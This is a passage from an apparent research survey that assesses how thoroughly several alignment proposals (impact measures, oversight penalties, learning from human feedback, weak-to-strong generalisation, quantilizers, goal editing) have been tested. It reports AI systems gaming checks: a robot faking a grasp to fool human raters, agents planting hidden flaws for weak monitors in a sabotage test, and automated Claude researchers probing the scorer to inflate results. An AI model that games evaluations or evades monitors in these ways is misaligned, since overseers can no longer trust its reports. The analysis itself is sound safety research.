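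Each run took about eight hours on one graphics chip, two hours longer than ordinary training, so limited computing power did not keep others from continuing the work. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) did use SafeLife to move beyond simple grid worlds.

### Why interest fell

Doubts about impact measures were public before the SafeLife results. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) describes a $30,000 grant to Turner. Oliver Habryka, who explained the grant, wrote that he thought impact measures were very unlikely to produce much concrete progress on the core problems of alignment. But he supported Turner's way of doing research and relied on the judgment of other researchers who were excited about the work. Turner responded by asking people in the field to explain their pessimism.

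Several answers concerned what counts as a change. Running a computer warms the air, which alters the weather, and eventually different people meet and have different children. If impact is measured physically, every action has an enormous impact, and a random auxiliary goal would mostly concern the positions of air molecules. Restricting the measure to things people care about requires teaching the agent what those things are, which is much of the problem designers hoped to avoid. Ignoring effects that are hard to predict is also risky, because the agent could cause harm through them without penalty.

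Other critics thought it would be hard to find a measure that doesn't depend on human values, prevents every catastrophe and still lets the agent do valuable work. A competitor could also gain an advantage by lowering or dropping the penalty. Paul Christiano's objection was more basic. He expected people to lose control gradually, as AI made the world change faster and become harder to follow. It is unclear what "low impact" means in that situation, since good outcomes may involve as much change as bad ones.

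*four ways an impact measure could help alignment* replies that some critics fault impact measures for not doing things they were never meant to do. That is a fair answer to Christiano, since a method can be worth having even if it prevents only sudden disasters. It doesn't answer the objection about air molecules, which is about whether the measure can do what it was meant to do.

One person who replied to Turner thought the most informative next step was to try impact measures beyond grid worlds, for example on Atari games. SafeLife was roughly such a test, and the results were encouraging. They are also some evidence against the worry about chaos, because small disturbances in SafeLife can spread widely. But SafeLife's world consists entirely of visible cells, so the agent never had to work out which features matter.

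After the SafeLife work, Turner said that he broadly agreed with the pessimism about using impact measures, but he still thought they were worth studying because the research kept producing surprising results and theory. He thought he might change direction in about two years, after finishing his doctorate. His thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), includes the work on attainable utility, but its title reflects his growing interest in why agents might seek power.

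Work on side effects didn't stop completely. *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) cites a 2021 method that uses the order in which events usually happen to learn which ones are reversible. But *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (Osogami, 2025) still described impact measures as limited to fairly simple environments such as grid worlds. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, published in May 2026, cites nothing later than 2021 in its discussion of earlier work on side effects. This evidence suggests that the work slowed a great deal, although it is not a count of papers.

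Researchers also had technical reasons to stop. The exact form of relative reachability compares every pair of states, which Krakovna and colleagues considered intractable beyond grid worlds. Osogami points out that an agent in an open-ended environment can't observe the full state. Doing nothing may also be impossible or dangerous. For example, an agent halfway through moving a company's database could do serious damage by stopping.

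### A version for language-model agents

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (William Overman and Mohsen Bayati) keeps the form of Turner's formula but changes its inputs. In their method, Calibrated Collective Oversight, a main agent proposes several actions and scores each for usefulness. Other models, the overseers, also score each action. The penalty for an action adds up how far each overseer's score for it differs from that overseer's score for a cautious fallback action. The system picks the action with the highest usefulness minus λ times the penalty. An overseer can be any program that produces a number, so nobody has to list the states of the world or calculate how well the agent could pursue other goals.

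The system also adjusts λ after each action to meet a target rate of harmful actions that the user sets, say 10%. With the step size that Overman and Bayati used for software tasks, λ rises by 0.27 after a harmful action and falls by 0.03 after a harmless one. Nine harmless actions offset the rise from one harmful action, so λ settles where about one action in ten does harm.

Overman and Bayati prove that, even if an adversary chooses the situations, the average rate of harm exceeds the target by at most an amount inversely proportional to the number of actions. They assume that the fallback is always harmless, that the overseers always score other actions differently from the fallback, and that the system learns after each action whether it did harm. Random errors and short delays in that feedback weaken the guarantee only slightly.

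Because λ falls after every harmless action, the system keeps taking more risks until something goes wrong, so it tends to use up the harm that the target allows. That may be acceptable for small bugs, but not for a disaster that must never happen. Overman and Bayati say the method is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes.

#### The software test

The main test used 300 real software issues. For each one, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a quick patch, a medium one and a thorough one. The quick patch was the fallback. In about half the cases, Sonnet had secret instructions to hide a security flaw in the thorough patch. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reviewed every patch, and each copy had only four randomly chosen project files for context.

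| How the patch was chosen | Patches with a hidden flaw | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the quick patch | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always the thorough patch | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The rate of hidden flaws stayed close to the target, as the theory predicts. It is much less clear that the overseers found the flaws. Someone could ignore the overseers, use the thorough patch in one randomly chosen case out of eleven, and use the quick patch in the rest. About 5% of the chosen patches would then have a hidden flaw, and about 13.5% of the issues would be solved, compared with 14.3% for the real system. At the rate of flaws in the 25% row, random choice would solve about 18.5%, compared with 19.7%. The differences are two to four issues out of 300.

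Choosing at random would require knowing in advance how often the thorough patch was flawed, whereas the real system adjusts by itself. When Overman and Bayati raised the share of sabotaged patches from 20% to 80% partway through, the system stayed within about two percentage points of its target. So the test supports the claim about calibration much more strongly than the claim that weak overseers can constrain a stronger agent. The medium patch never contained a planted flaw either, and the main results don't show how well always choosing it would have worked.

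#### Text games and a direct comparison

The results were better on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games with moral choices. In one game, a target of 15% reduced the rate of ethical violations from 21.5% to 12.7% with no loss of reward. In another, a target of 10% reduced it from 30.0% to 8.2% while keeping 76% of the reward. These games have no "do nothing" option, so Overman and Bayati's baseline was the action with the fewest violations, as judged by a language model with a list of 13 kinds of violation. This solves the baseline problem by building a good measure of right and wrong into the system from the start.

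Overman and Bayati also compared their adjustable penalty with the fixed penalty of attainable utility preservation in a grid world where the danger changed with the seasons. At nearly the same rate of harm, about 23%, the adjustable penalty earned a reward of 70 and the fixed one earned 62. The fixed penalty made the agent wait for up to 33 steps in a row in winter, when there was little to harm.

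### Tool calls that can't be undone

Kovalenko and Redchych dropped the penalty formula in October 2026 but kept the concern about irreversible changes, which they trace to relative reachability. They label each tool in their simulated office as calculating, reading, writing, or making an irreversible change. Sending an email counts as irreversible because the recipients may already have read it. An agent has to propose any irreversible action and wait for the user to confirm it.

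Before further training, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, deleted or sent something without confirmation 94 times in the main test. Training on correct examples raised its success rate on familiar kinds of task from 53% to 99%, but the habit of asking for confirmation carried over only partly to unfamiliar tools. The first trained versions were not given the labels and had linked the habit to the names of particular tools.

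This approach avoids both of the old technical obstacles. The toolmaker labels irreversible actions, so the agent doesn't need to compare states of the world, and asking the user takes the place of doing nothing. But each label applies to a single call, and Osogami's main worry is that thousands of actions that each look harmless could add up to a disaster. Asking for confirmation before a deletion does little to prevent that.

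Recent theoretical work has also revived the old comparison with doing nothing. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) measure how bad an outcome is against two reference points, a world in which nobody deploys the agent and a world whose state has nothing to do with what people want. An outcome with a broken vase is slightly worse than the first world, while a catastrophe is much of the way down to the second. This helps define what an impact measure should prevent, but it doesn't provide a method for doing so.

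### Levels of testing

Calibrated Collective Oversight is better seen as a successor to attainable utility preservation than as a test of it. The original claim was that an agent could avoid serious harm without anyone specifying what counts as harm, because harmful actions tend to change how well it can achieve many unrelated goals. The new method relies on overseers with opinions about safety or ethics, and on feedback about which actions did harm, so its results would look much the same even if the original claim were false.

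The original proposals are therefore still at level 3, a toy setting, even though SafeLife was much larger than the first grid worlds. The successor is at level 4 because it runs on existing language models without training them. Kovalenko and Redchych did train language models, but to follow a rule about confirmation rather than to minimise a measure of impact. The safety claim that a penalty can contain a capable agent with the wrong goal has been tested only in toy settings, such as the off-switch world.

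A test on language models looks more feasible now than it did in 2020. Many agents work inside isolated copies of a computer system, where researchers can record the full state, restore it and see what happens if the agent does nothing. They could give such an agent a flawed task and a few unrelated auxiliary goals, then check whether the penalty stops the agent from damaging files it wasn't told to protect.

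## Human feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation

The first experiments on debate and amplification used simple programs in place of the debaters and the human expert. By contrast, the papers that made learning from human feedback (2017) and weak-to-strong generalisation (2023) known reported experiments that ran the full procedure and measured how well it worked.

### Learning from comparisons

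Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to train agents on tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but can't demonstrate it or write a formula that rewards it. Other researchers had already trained simple agents on human ratings, and Christiano had first written about the approach in 2015. Nobody can rate every action of an agent that needs thousands of hours of practice, so Christiano and colleagues used a reward model.

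Three processes run at the same time:

- The agent acts, and reinforcement learning trains it to earn as much predicted reward as possible.
- A person watches two clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one.
- The reward model adjusts its predictions to fit the choices people have made so far.

The reward model gives each moment of a clip a reward. If the totals for two clips are R₁ and R₂, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first clip is:

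exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

With totals of 3 and 2, for example, the chance that the person picks the first clip is 73%. If the person picks the second clip, training lowers the first total and raises the second.

The agents never saw the true score, but about 700 comparisons were enough for them to nearly match ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks. Results were mixed on seven Atari games, which took 5,500 comparisons each. On some games the agents matched or beat agents trained on the score, but on Qbert the agent trained by people never got past the first level. Five hours of labelling for one game cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, and the computing cost about $25.

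The method also worked where no score existed. A simulated one-legged robot learned to backflip from 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the team spent two hours writing a reward formula for the same trick, and the result was less elegant.

Some agents exploited the feedback. In one test, a program that knew the true score made the comparisons in place of people. When it made them all at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to very long volleys. Collecting comparisons throughout training helped to prevent this. In another task, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding it. Someone noticed the trick, so OpenAI added thick white lines to the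 scene to help people judge depth. ARC's example of a diamond stolen from a vault describes the same problem in a case where nobody notices the deception.

### From games to a product

A 2017 attempt to use the method on language models did not look promising enough to scale up, so the next results also came from games. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) added expert demonstrations and reached superhuman scores on two of nine games, again without using the games' own scores. They also found more cases of agents exploiting the reward model.

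Language models had improved enough for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) to report a clear success. Its models' summaries of Reddit posts were better than the human-written reference summaries, and better than those of much larger models that had learned only from examples.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022) then applied the method to GPT-3 and requests from OpenAI's customers. About 40 contractors wrote example answers for the model to imitate and ranked the answers it produced. The researchers trained a reward model on the rankings, then used reinforcement learning to train GPT-3 to score well on the reward model. OpenAI called the result InstructGPT.

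The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions. They also preferred InstructGPT to a version trained only on the example answers about 73% of the time, so training on the rankings led to further improvement. Contractors who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences.

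This made the method commercially valuable because a model with less than a hundredth of the parameters costs far less to run. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) also reports that the method needed less than 2% of the computation and data used in pre-training. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' requests, spending more on alignment was better value than training larger models.

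Training with human feedback did lower scores on some standard language tests, a drop OpenAI called an **alignment tax**. Mixing some of the original pre-training text back in removed most of it. OpenAI said the drop mattered because developers are less likely to adopt a technique that makes models worse at tasks people care about. In January 2022 it made InstructGPT the default model for customers using its programming interface, the first time it had applied its alignment research to a product. Human feedback later became a core part of training assistants such as ChatGPT. Arb Research estimated in 2025 that the equivalent of more than 500 full-time staff across most of the large AI companies were working on this kind of post-training.

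### What its developers said it would not solve

OpenAI warned in 2017 that the method was only as good as the evaluator's sense of what correct behaviour looks like. In The Register's *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer* (2017), Dario Amodei, who worked on the project, said that the results were limited to very simple environments.

The second limit no longer applied by 2022, but the first still did. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that work on current systems gives quick evidence about what works, but does not directly address problems that arise only with superhuman systems. They saw human feedback as a building block for debate, amplification and similar proposals.

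Ouyang and colleagues also reported InstructGPT's faults. On tasks where everything should come from the supplied text, it made up facts in 21% of answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It usually obeyed harmful instructions, and when told to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size. It also hedged too much. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. The researchers suspect they caused the hedging by telling contractors to reward humility.

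Readers can see these faults, and developers can train against them. InstructGPT's popularity provides no evidence about faults that look like good answers.

### Training a strong model on weak labels

In December 2023, OpenAI's Superalignment team tested what happens when the supervisor knows less than the model. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) replaced the human supervisor with a small language model and trained a large one on its labels. The team hoped that the large model already understood the task from pre-training, and that the labels only had to show it which task people meant. The danger was that the large model would learn to predict the labels, including the mistakes, as the human simulator does in ARC's report on eliciting latent knowledge.

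The experiment has three steps:

1. Train a small model on correct answers, then have it label new examples. This is the weak supervisor.
2. Train a large model on those labels. This is the student.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers. Its accuracy is the ceiling, an estimate of how well the student could do if it used everything it knows.

The measure of success is the **performance gap recovered**, or PGR:

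PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor gets 60% of questions right, the student 75% and the ceiling model 85%. The PGR is (75 − 60) / (85 − 60) = 0.6, so the student has recovered 60% of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. A student that copies its supervisor scores 0, and one that matches the ceiling scores 1. A student with a high PGR can still make many mistakes. In this example, even one with a perfect score would get 15% of the questions wrong.

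Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which was pre-trained with about ten million times as much computation as the smallest.

| Task | Gap recovered by plain training on weak labels | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions, on subjects such as ethics and common sense | More than 20%, and often above 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers: from about 25% to nearly 80% with the weakest supervisor and largest student |
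| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, but sometimes above 40% when the two models were closer in size | Passing the labels up through models of intermediate size |
| Predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | First training the student on the conversations without the ratings: 10 to 20 points more |

Students nearly always did better than their supervisors, even though the training rewarded them for agreeing. But the results were weakest on the last task, the one closest to how developers align models in practice. Burns and colleagues took this as evidence that ordinary human feedback would probably scale poorly to superhuman models.

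When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the student often improved at first and then got worse as it learned the supervisor's errors. On the language questions, stopping training at the best moment would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap, but the experimenters could find that moment only by looking at the correct answers.

### Where the analogy breaks down

Burns and colleagues named two ways their experiment may be easier than the real problem. The first is that future models will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, because they learn from human writing, whereas the students had no comparable practice at predicting small language models. Larger students copied their supervisors' errors less than smaller students did.

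An experiment in the paper's appendix suggests that this difference matters a great deal. Burns and colleagues added a sentence to every question stating whether the supervisor thought the answer was correct, so the student could copy the label instead of predicting it. Plain training then recovered 0.2% of the gap, down from about 20%, and rewarding confidence recovered about 5%, down from about 80%. This is an extreme case, because in practice the overseer's opinion won't be written into every question. But it shows that good results can depend on the student being bad at imitating its supervisor, and models are likely to get better at imitating people.

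The second difference is that people already know the answers to all these questions, and the students' pre-training data probably included similar material. Knowledge that nobody has written down may be harder to draw out. In a more encouraging test with images, a student that had learned from unlabelled pictures recovered about half of the gap when an older image classifier supervised it.

Burns and colleagues also listed assumptions behind their wider plan, including that a model that has only been pre-trained has no long-term goals of its own and isn't trying to deceive anyone. They described their methods as proofs of concept and did not recommend deploying them.

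### Follow-up work and the automated researchers

Other groups could repeat the experiment with any two models, and many did. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites more than a dozen other papers on the subject, and *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes the three steps as the usual procedure.

Some of this work suggests that the supervisor can't be much weaker than the student. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) found larger improvements when the two were closer in ability. This is discouraging for supervising systems far beyond human level, although it may support moving up in small steps, as in the chess experiment. A theoretical analysis, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), attributes the main limits to the quality of the supervisor and to training the student too closely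 on the supervisor's labels. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) warns that a misaligned supervisor could pass its misalignment on to the student, but did not test this for lack of suitable data.

The largest jump in PGR came from research done by AI. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they had given the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings. The supervisor had half a billion parameters and the student four billion. Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods on a set of chat preferences and reached a PGR of 0.23. The copies of Claude reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. One of their methods scored 0.93 and used contrast-consistent search, the 2022 technique for finding truth in a model's activations,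 to decide which of the supervisor's labels to trust.

The 0.97 figure is probably too high, because the AI researchers could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. Some trained many versions of a model and kept the one that happened to score highest. Some changed their answer to a single question and checked whether the score rose, which revealed the correct answer. On a separate set of programming questions, they ignored the supervisor and ran the code to see whether it worked. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) says the team disqualified the entries it caught.

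Results on new tasks are a better guide. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, after some adjustment of its settings. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made programming worse. Wen and colleagues also took a method that had scored 0.78 on the small models and tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 in Anthropic's own training system. Performance improved by half a point, which could be due to chance. They suspect that they set the method up badly, and they tried only one, so this is weak evidence that the ideas fail on larger models. Still, a PGR near 1 on two small models is little evidence of what a company could use.

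Anthropic chose this problem because it has a single objective measure of success, PGR, which most alignment problems lack. (In August 2026, Anthropic reported a follow-up in which Claude was set to improve scores on public tests for failures such as deception and flattery.) But calculating PGR requires the correct answers, which people overseeing a system they can't check won't have. They would have to develop a method on questions with known answers and trust it on the rest. The uneven results on new tasks show that this would be risky.

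### Why the tests came quickly

The models these experiments needed already existed. In 2017 a single GPU could train an Atari agent in about a day, and weak-to-strong experiments work with small open models and no human participants. Each experiment produced a number that a team could try to raise, such as a game score, a preference rate or the performance gap recovered (PGR). One team could run each experiment without recruiting skilled debaters or people who could split a hard question into parts.

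Weak-to-strong generalisation is especially informative because it addresses the same worry as eliciting latent knowledge, a problem ARC had published two years earlier. ARC rejected any training strategy that could fail in some possible situation, whereas Burns and colleagues counted partial success as progress, which let researchers work on the problem every day.

PGR gives partial credit, but because it is an average, it can hide the failures that matter most. A student could still have a PGR close to 1 if it answered honestly except when lying would help it. None of these students had any reason to lie, and their supervisors' mistakes were not deliberate. Tests of human feedback have a similar gap, since the people comparing backflips or chat answers could usually see which was better.

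Burns and colleagues suggested tests that would come closer to the real problem. One is to have eight- or nine-year-old children supervise the strongest models, to see whether human errors have the same effect as those of small models. Another is to train a model against a reward model that learned from weak labels, to see whether the trained model exploits the reward model's remaining errors. Their experiments measured only how accurately the reward model predicted people's preferences. They also warned that empirical alignment research often favours what is useful today over what resembles the future problem.

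### Levels of testing

Human feedback reached level 3 in 2017 with simulated robots and Atari games, level 5 by 2020 with summaries, and level 6 by January 2022 with InstructGPT. Weak-to-strong generalisation was at level 5 when it was published, because the weak labels were used to train a language model. After the trial with Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic had little reason to take the method to level 6.

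The safety claim for weak-to-strong generalisation is at level 2. The experiments use questions with known answers to test one of its premises, that a strong model can be more accurate than the flawed labels it learns from. Ouyang and colleagues made no such safety claim for human feedback alone, and the robot that only appeared to grasp an object was already evidence against such a claim in 2017.

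## Quantilizers, natural abstractions and the learning-theoretic agenda

Quantilizers, natural abstractions and the learning-theoretic agenda began as mathematics, unlike human feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation, and few people have tested any of them. Quantilizers take little compute to run, but they closely resemble a method that researchers already study under another name. The proposal based on natural abstractions needs tools that nobody has built, and the learning-theoretic agenda doesn't yet describe a system to build.

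### Quantilizers

In 2015 Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, proposed an alternative to agents that always take the highest-scoring option. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes an agent whose only goal is to profit from trading shares, so it takes no care to avoid causing a crash.

A **quantilizer** starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as the trading plans human traders might propose. It ranks the plans by expected profit, keeps the best fraction q, and picks one of those at random, weighted by how likely the traders were to propose it. It imitates the traders when q is 1, and as q approaches zero it comes closer to always picking the plan with the highest expected profit that any of them might propose.

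The appeal of the method is a bound on harm. Let D(*a*) be the probability of action *a* under the trusted distribution. Keeping only the top fraction leaves a total probability of q, so the quantilizer has to multiply what remains by 1/q to make the probabilities add up to one. Its own probability for any action, Q(*a*), is therefore at most D(*a*)/q. If h(*a*) is the expected harm from an action, and is never negative, then:

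Σ Q(*a*) h(*a*) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(*a*) h(*a*)

So the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times the expected harm from imitating the traders. Suppose q is 0.01 and one in a million of the traders' plans would cause a crash. In the worst case, all of those plans are among the most profitable 1%, and the quantilizer has a one in ten thousand chance of picking one. An agent that always picks the most profitable plan has no such limit, because if that plan would cause a crash, the agent is certain to pick it.

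The bound covers only a single choice. An agent that makes 10,000 separate choices, each with a one-in-ten-thousand risk of disaster, has about a 63% chance of causing at least one. The problem is worse if a disaster takes several steps, because three choices that can each multiply the probability by 100 can together multiply it by a million. Designers can avoid this by having the agent choose a whole policy at once, but then they need a trusted distribution over policies.

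They also need to know how harmful the trusted actions are. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) showed that good average results are not enough when the score leaves out benefits as well as harms. If half of the traders' plans have a large hidden benefit and half have an equally large hidden harm, the two cancel out on average, but the top 1% could consist entirely of harmful plans. *Embedded Agency* (2019) adds that lowering q appears to improve performance until the system fails, possibly without warning. A quantilizer that builds new agents or modifies itself also has no particular reason to make its successors quantilizers.

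#### The tests, and best-of-n

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) extended the theory to agents that act over many steps. Carey then tested quantilizers in three simple games, each with a score that differed from what the designer wanted. Carey used recordings of people playing as the trusted distribution and trained a neural network to imitate the highest-scoring ones.

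| Game | What the score rewarded | What the designer wanted | Quantilizer compared with an optimiser | Quantilizer compared with plain imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Being far to the right | Reaching the finish quickly | Better | Somewhat worse |
| Hopper | Leaning forward | Moving forward without falling | Better | Much better when q was 0.01, otherwise similar |
| Video Pinball | Points | Points without trapping the ball between two bumpers | Better | Somewhat worse |

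The paper's abstract reports that quantilization beat the baselines, but it clearly beat imitation only in Pinball, which was also the only game where the theoretical guarantee applied. However, the guarantee covers an exact quantilizer, and the network could only approximate one from 380 recordings.

Apparently no one has published a test of quantilization on language models under that name. A closely related method is best-of-n sampling, in which a model produces n answers and a program keeps the one that scores highest. Khan and colleagues used it to make their debaters more persuasive. Best-of-n makes any particular answer at most n times as likely as it would be in a single sample, so the best of 100 has the same bound, a factor of 100, as a quantilizer with q = 0.01. The main difference is that best-of-n always takes the top answer in its sample, while a quantilizer picks at random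 among good ones.

Researchers have studied best-of-n a good deal, including how it fails. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) explains that a reward model may be accurate on typical answers and wrong on unusual ones, so a search for the highest score tends to find its mistakes. It proposes lowering the scores of answers the reward model is unsure about. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found the same problem in models that control robots. As n grew, selection increasingly favoured actions that looked better than they were. With 75 candidates, the researchers tried choosing at random with a preference for high scores, which is close to what a quantilizer does. This helped modestly, but no single setting was best for both completing tasks and avoiding violations. The paper also reports that similar hedging reduced reward hacking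 in language models, citing work that includes *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025).

A researcher could therefore test quantilizers on a language model in an afternoon, but might learn little that the work on best-of-n doesn't already show. The distinctive claim about quantilizers concerns rare disasters, and confirming a one-in-ten-thousand risk by sampling takes tens of thousands of trials and a reliable way to recognise each disaster. Experiments are needed to test whether anyone can supply a safe enough starting distribution, not to test the bound itself. For a language model, the obvious candidate is its own ordinary output, but the safety of that output is already in doubt.

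### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Quantilizers don't require insight into how an agent thinks. John Wentworth, an independent researcher, has pursued the opposite approach, which depends on finding recognisable concepts inside an AI. *Abstractions are not Natural*, a critique of Wentworth's hypothesis, describes it as the claim that many kinds of minds will converge on the same useful summaries of the world.

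Wentworth's standard example, in *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), is a box of gas. Every collision between molecules magnifies any uncertainty about how they are moving. An observer who doesn't know the starting positions perfectly can soon use only the gas's energy, volume and number of molecules to predict its behavior. This is as true for a superintelligence as for a person, so both have reason to use a concept like temperature.

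His recent mathematics concerns **natural latents**, which are pieces of information about a system that have two properties. The information can be recovered from many separate parts of the system, just as a thermometer gives about the same reading anywhere in the box. It also accounts for what distant parts have in common, so anyone who knows the temperature learns nothing more about one corner by studying another.

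If other concepts work like this, a capable model should contain something close to the human concept of a tree, and perhaps of what a user intends. That would largely solve ontology identification, which ARC considered the hardest part of eliciting latent knowledge.

### Redirecting a model's goal

Wentworth built an alignment proposal on the hypothesis in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022). It assumes that the model plans with a general search process, which takes a goal and looks for ways to achieve it. Developers would carry out three steps:

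1. Find the model's internal concept for whatever they want it to pursue, such as the user's intention.
2. Find the search process.
3. Rewire the search so that it pursues that concept.

If this worked, it would remove the inner alignment problem, because developers would set the model's goal directly instead of hoping that training produced the right one. They would still have to choose a good goal. Wentworth didn't think the method was robust enough for a superintelligence, since a slightly wrong goal could be disastrous.

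Readers of the post mostly criticized the assumption about search. One argued that no model has the computing power to compare every plan. If it considers only ten, most of the intelligence lies in how it generates them, and changing the criterion for choosing among them may achieve little. Another gave the example of Stockfish, a chess program that uses shortcuts to estimate which moves lead to a win. Someone who wanted it to keep as many pawns as possible instead would have to replace most of those shortcuts.

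Wentworth replied that a general search can create shortcuts for new goals. For instance, ignoring the walls of a maze gives the straight-line distance to any destination, which is a useful guide. People can also take on very different tasks, such as housing 13 guests at two days' notice or shipping books abroad by Christmas. The first critic eventually accepted that a model might be built this way and saw no strong reason redirecting it would fail, but still expected real models to rely more on habits suited to their training.

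Other objections concern the concepts. *The pointer resolution problem* argues that a model's concept of what people care about could be too fuzzy to serve as a target. A reader of *The Plan − 2025 Update* suggested that ideas such as love and humour, unlike the energy of a gas, depend on having a human kind of mind. This seems the most serious objection, because the hypothesis could be right about trees and temperature and still fail for the concepts that alignment needs. Wentworth's partial answer is that developers should look for a target the model can express easily, and he guessed that "user intention" would be easier than "human values".

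### Tests of the premises

Evidence on whether networks converge on the same concepts is mixed. Image-recognition networks often develop similar features, and the chess program AlphaZero learned concepts that human players use. But networks with the same design, trained on the same algebra problems in the same order, can represent those problems in different ways. Even strong convergence would not show that anyone can find and use the relevant concept.

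Several groups have looked for goals inside small agents. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a network trained to reach cheese that was always near the top-right corner of a maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. The researchers found that 11 of the 128 channels at one layer tracked the cheese. By changing one of that layer's 32,768 activations, they could often send the network towards a location they chose. This control was only partial, and moving the cheese itself worked better, which suggests that the network also tracked the cheese in ways they hadn't found.

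*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* was inspired directly by Wentworth's proposal. The agent, a network with about five million parameters, played a game similar to Minecraft in which it gathered materials, made tools and fought monsters. Probes of its activations predicted its next objective no better than probes of what it could see on the screen, so there was no sign of an explicit goal to edit. The researcher then trained copies of the agent on single tasks, such as hunting cows, and copied at most 1% of their weights, those that had changed most, into the original. The original then pursued the new task about as well as the retrained copy. The post interprets these results to mean that the agent has separate reflexes for particular goals, some of which can be strengthened, and no general search that could pursue any goal.

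Other agents do seem to search. According to *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a trained game-playing agent forms several plans at once, working both forwards and backwards, and improves them when given extra time to compute. But researchers have no practical way to test in that game whether they could redirect the search. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that a language model moving around a grid keeps a rough internal map of where it and the goal are.

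The largest model whose goal was edited in these experiments is OpenVLA, which has seven billion parameters and controls a robot arm. In *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model*, Srivastava and Aqlan (2026) used ten simulated tasks that share one scene, so only the instruction determines what the robot should do. Adding fixed values to the activations for the instruction's words at an early layer made the robot do a different task in 12 of 18 runs. Fixed edits at later layers never worked. The successful edit changed how the model processed its instruction, which is closer to giving it a different instruction than to modifying a search process.

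These results show that researchers can sometimes find and change something like a goal. They give little support to the assumption that one general search controls a model's behaviour, and the maze network and the Minecraft-like agent are some evidence against it. Wentworth could reply that small agents are not intelligent enough to need such a search. That may be true, but then the assumption is hard to test before the systems that matter exist.

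### The learning-theoretic agenda

Vanessa Kosoy leads a more ambitious mathematical programme. According to Arb Research, it aims to develop a theory of intelligent agents that covers both people and the AIs people would want, and that precisely defines what it means for two agents to be aligned. The theory should also make it possible to translate between an AI's way of describing the world and a person's. The researchers hope to use it to derive formal requirements for a training method that produces agents similar to the aligned agent in their model. Arb Research estimated that the equivalent of three full-time staff were working on the programme in 2025.

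They seek results such as **regret bounds**. Regret is the difference between the reward an agent earned and what it would have earned by following the best available policy from the start. Suppose a theorem limits an agent's total regret to 10 times the square root of the number of decisions. Regret can then average up to 1 point per decision over the first 100 decisions, but at most 0.01 over the first million. Such a theorem guarantees that the agent learns, but only in the kinds of environment the theorem covers.

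Ordinary guarantees of this sort often assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes, or that a correct description of the world is among the hypotheses it considers. Neither assumption is safe for an AI in a world far more complicated than itself. Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed **infra-Bayesianism** partly to relax the second assumption. An infra-Bayesian agent can hold a hypothesis that describes only part of the world, such as "every second card in this deck is red", and assume the worst about everything else when it plans.

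In the learning-theoretic agenda, theory comes first because the training requirements are meant to follow from the definition of an aligned agent. Without that definition, an experimenter would not know what to build or measure. Researchers could try infra-Bayesian learning algorithms on small problems, but this would test a component of the theory, not a method for aligning an AI.

### Would an experiment now be informative?

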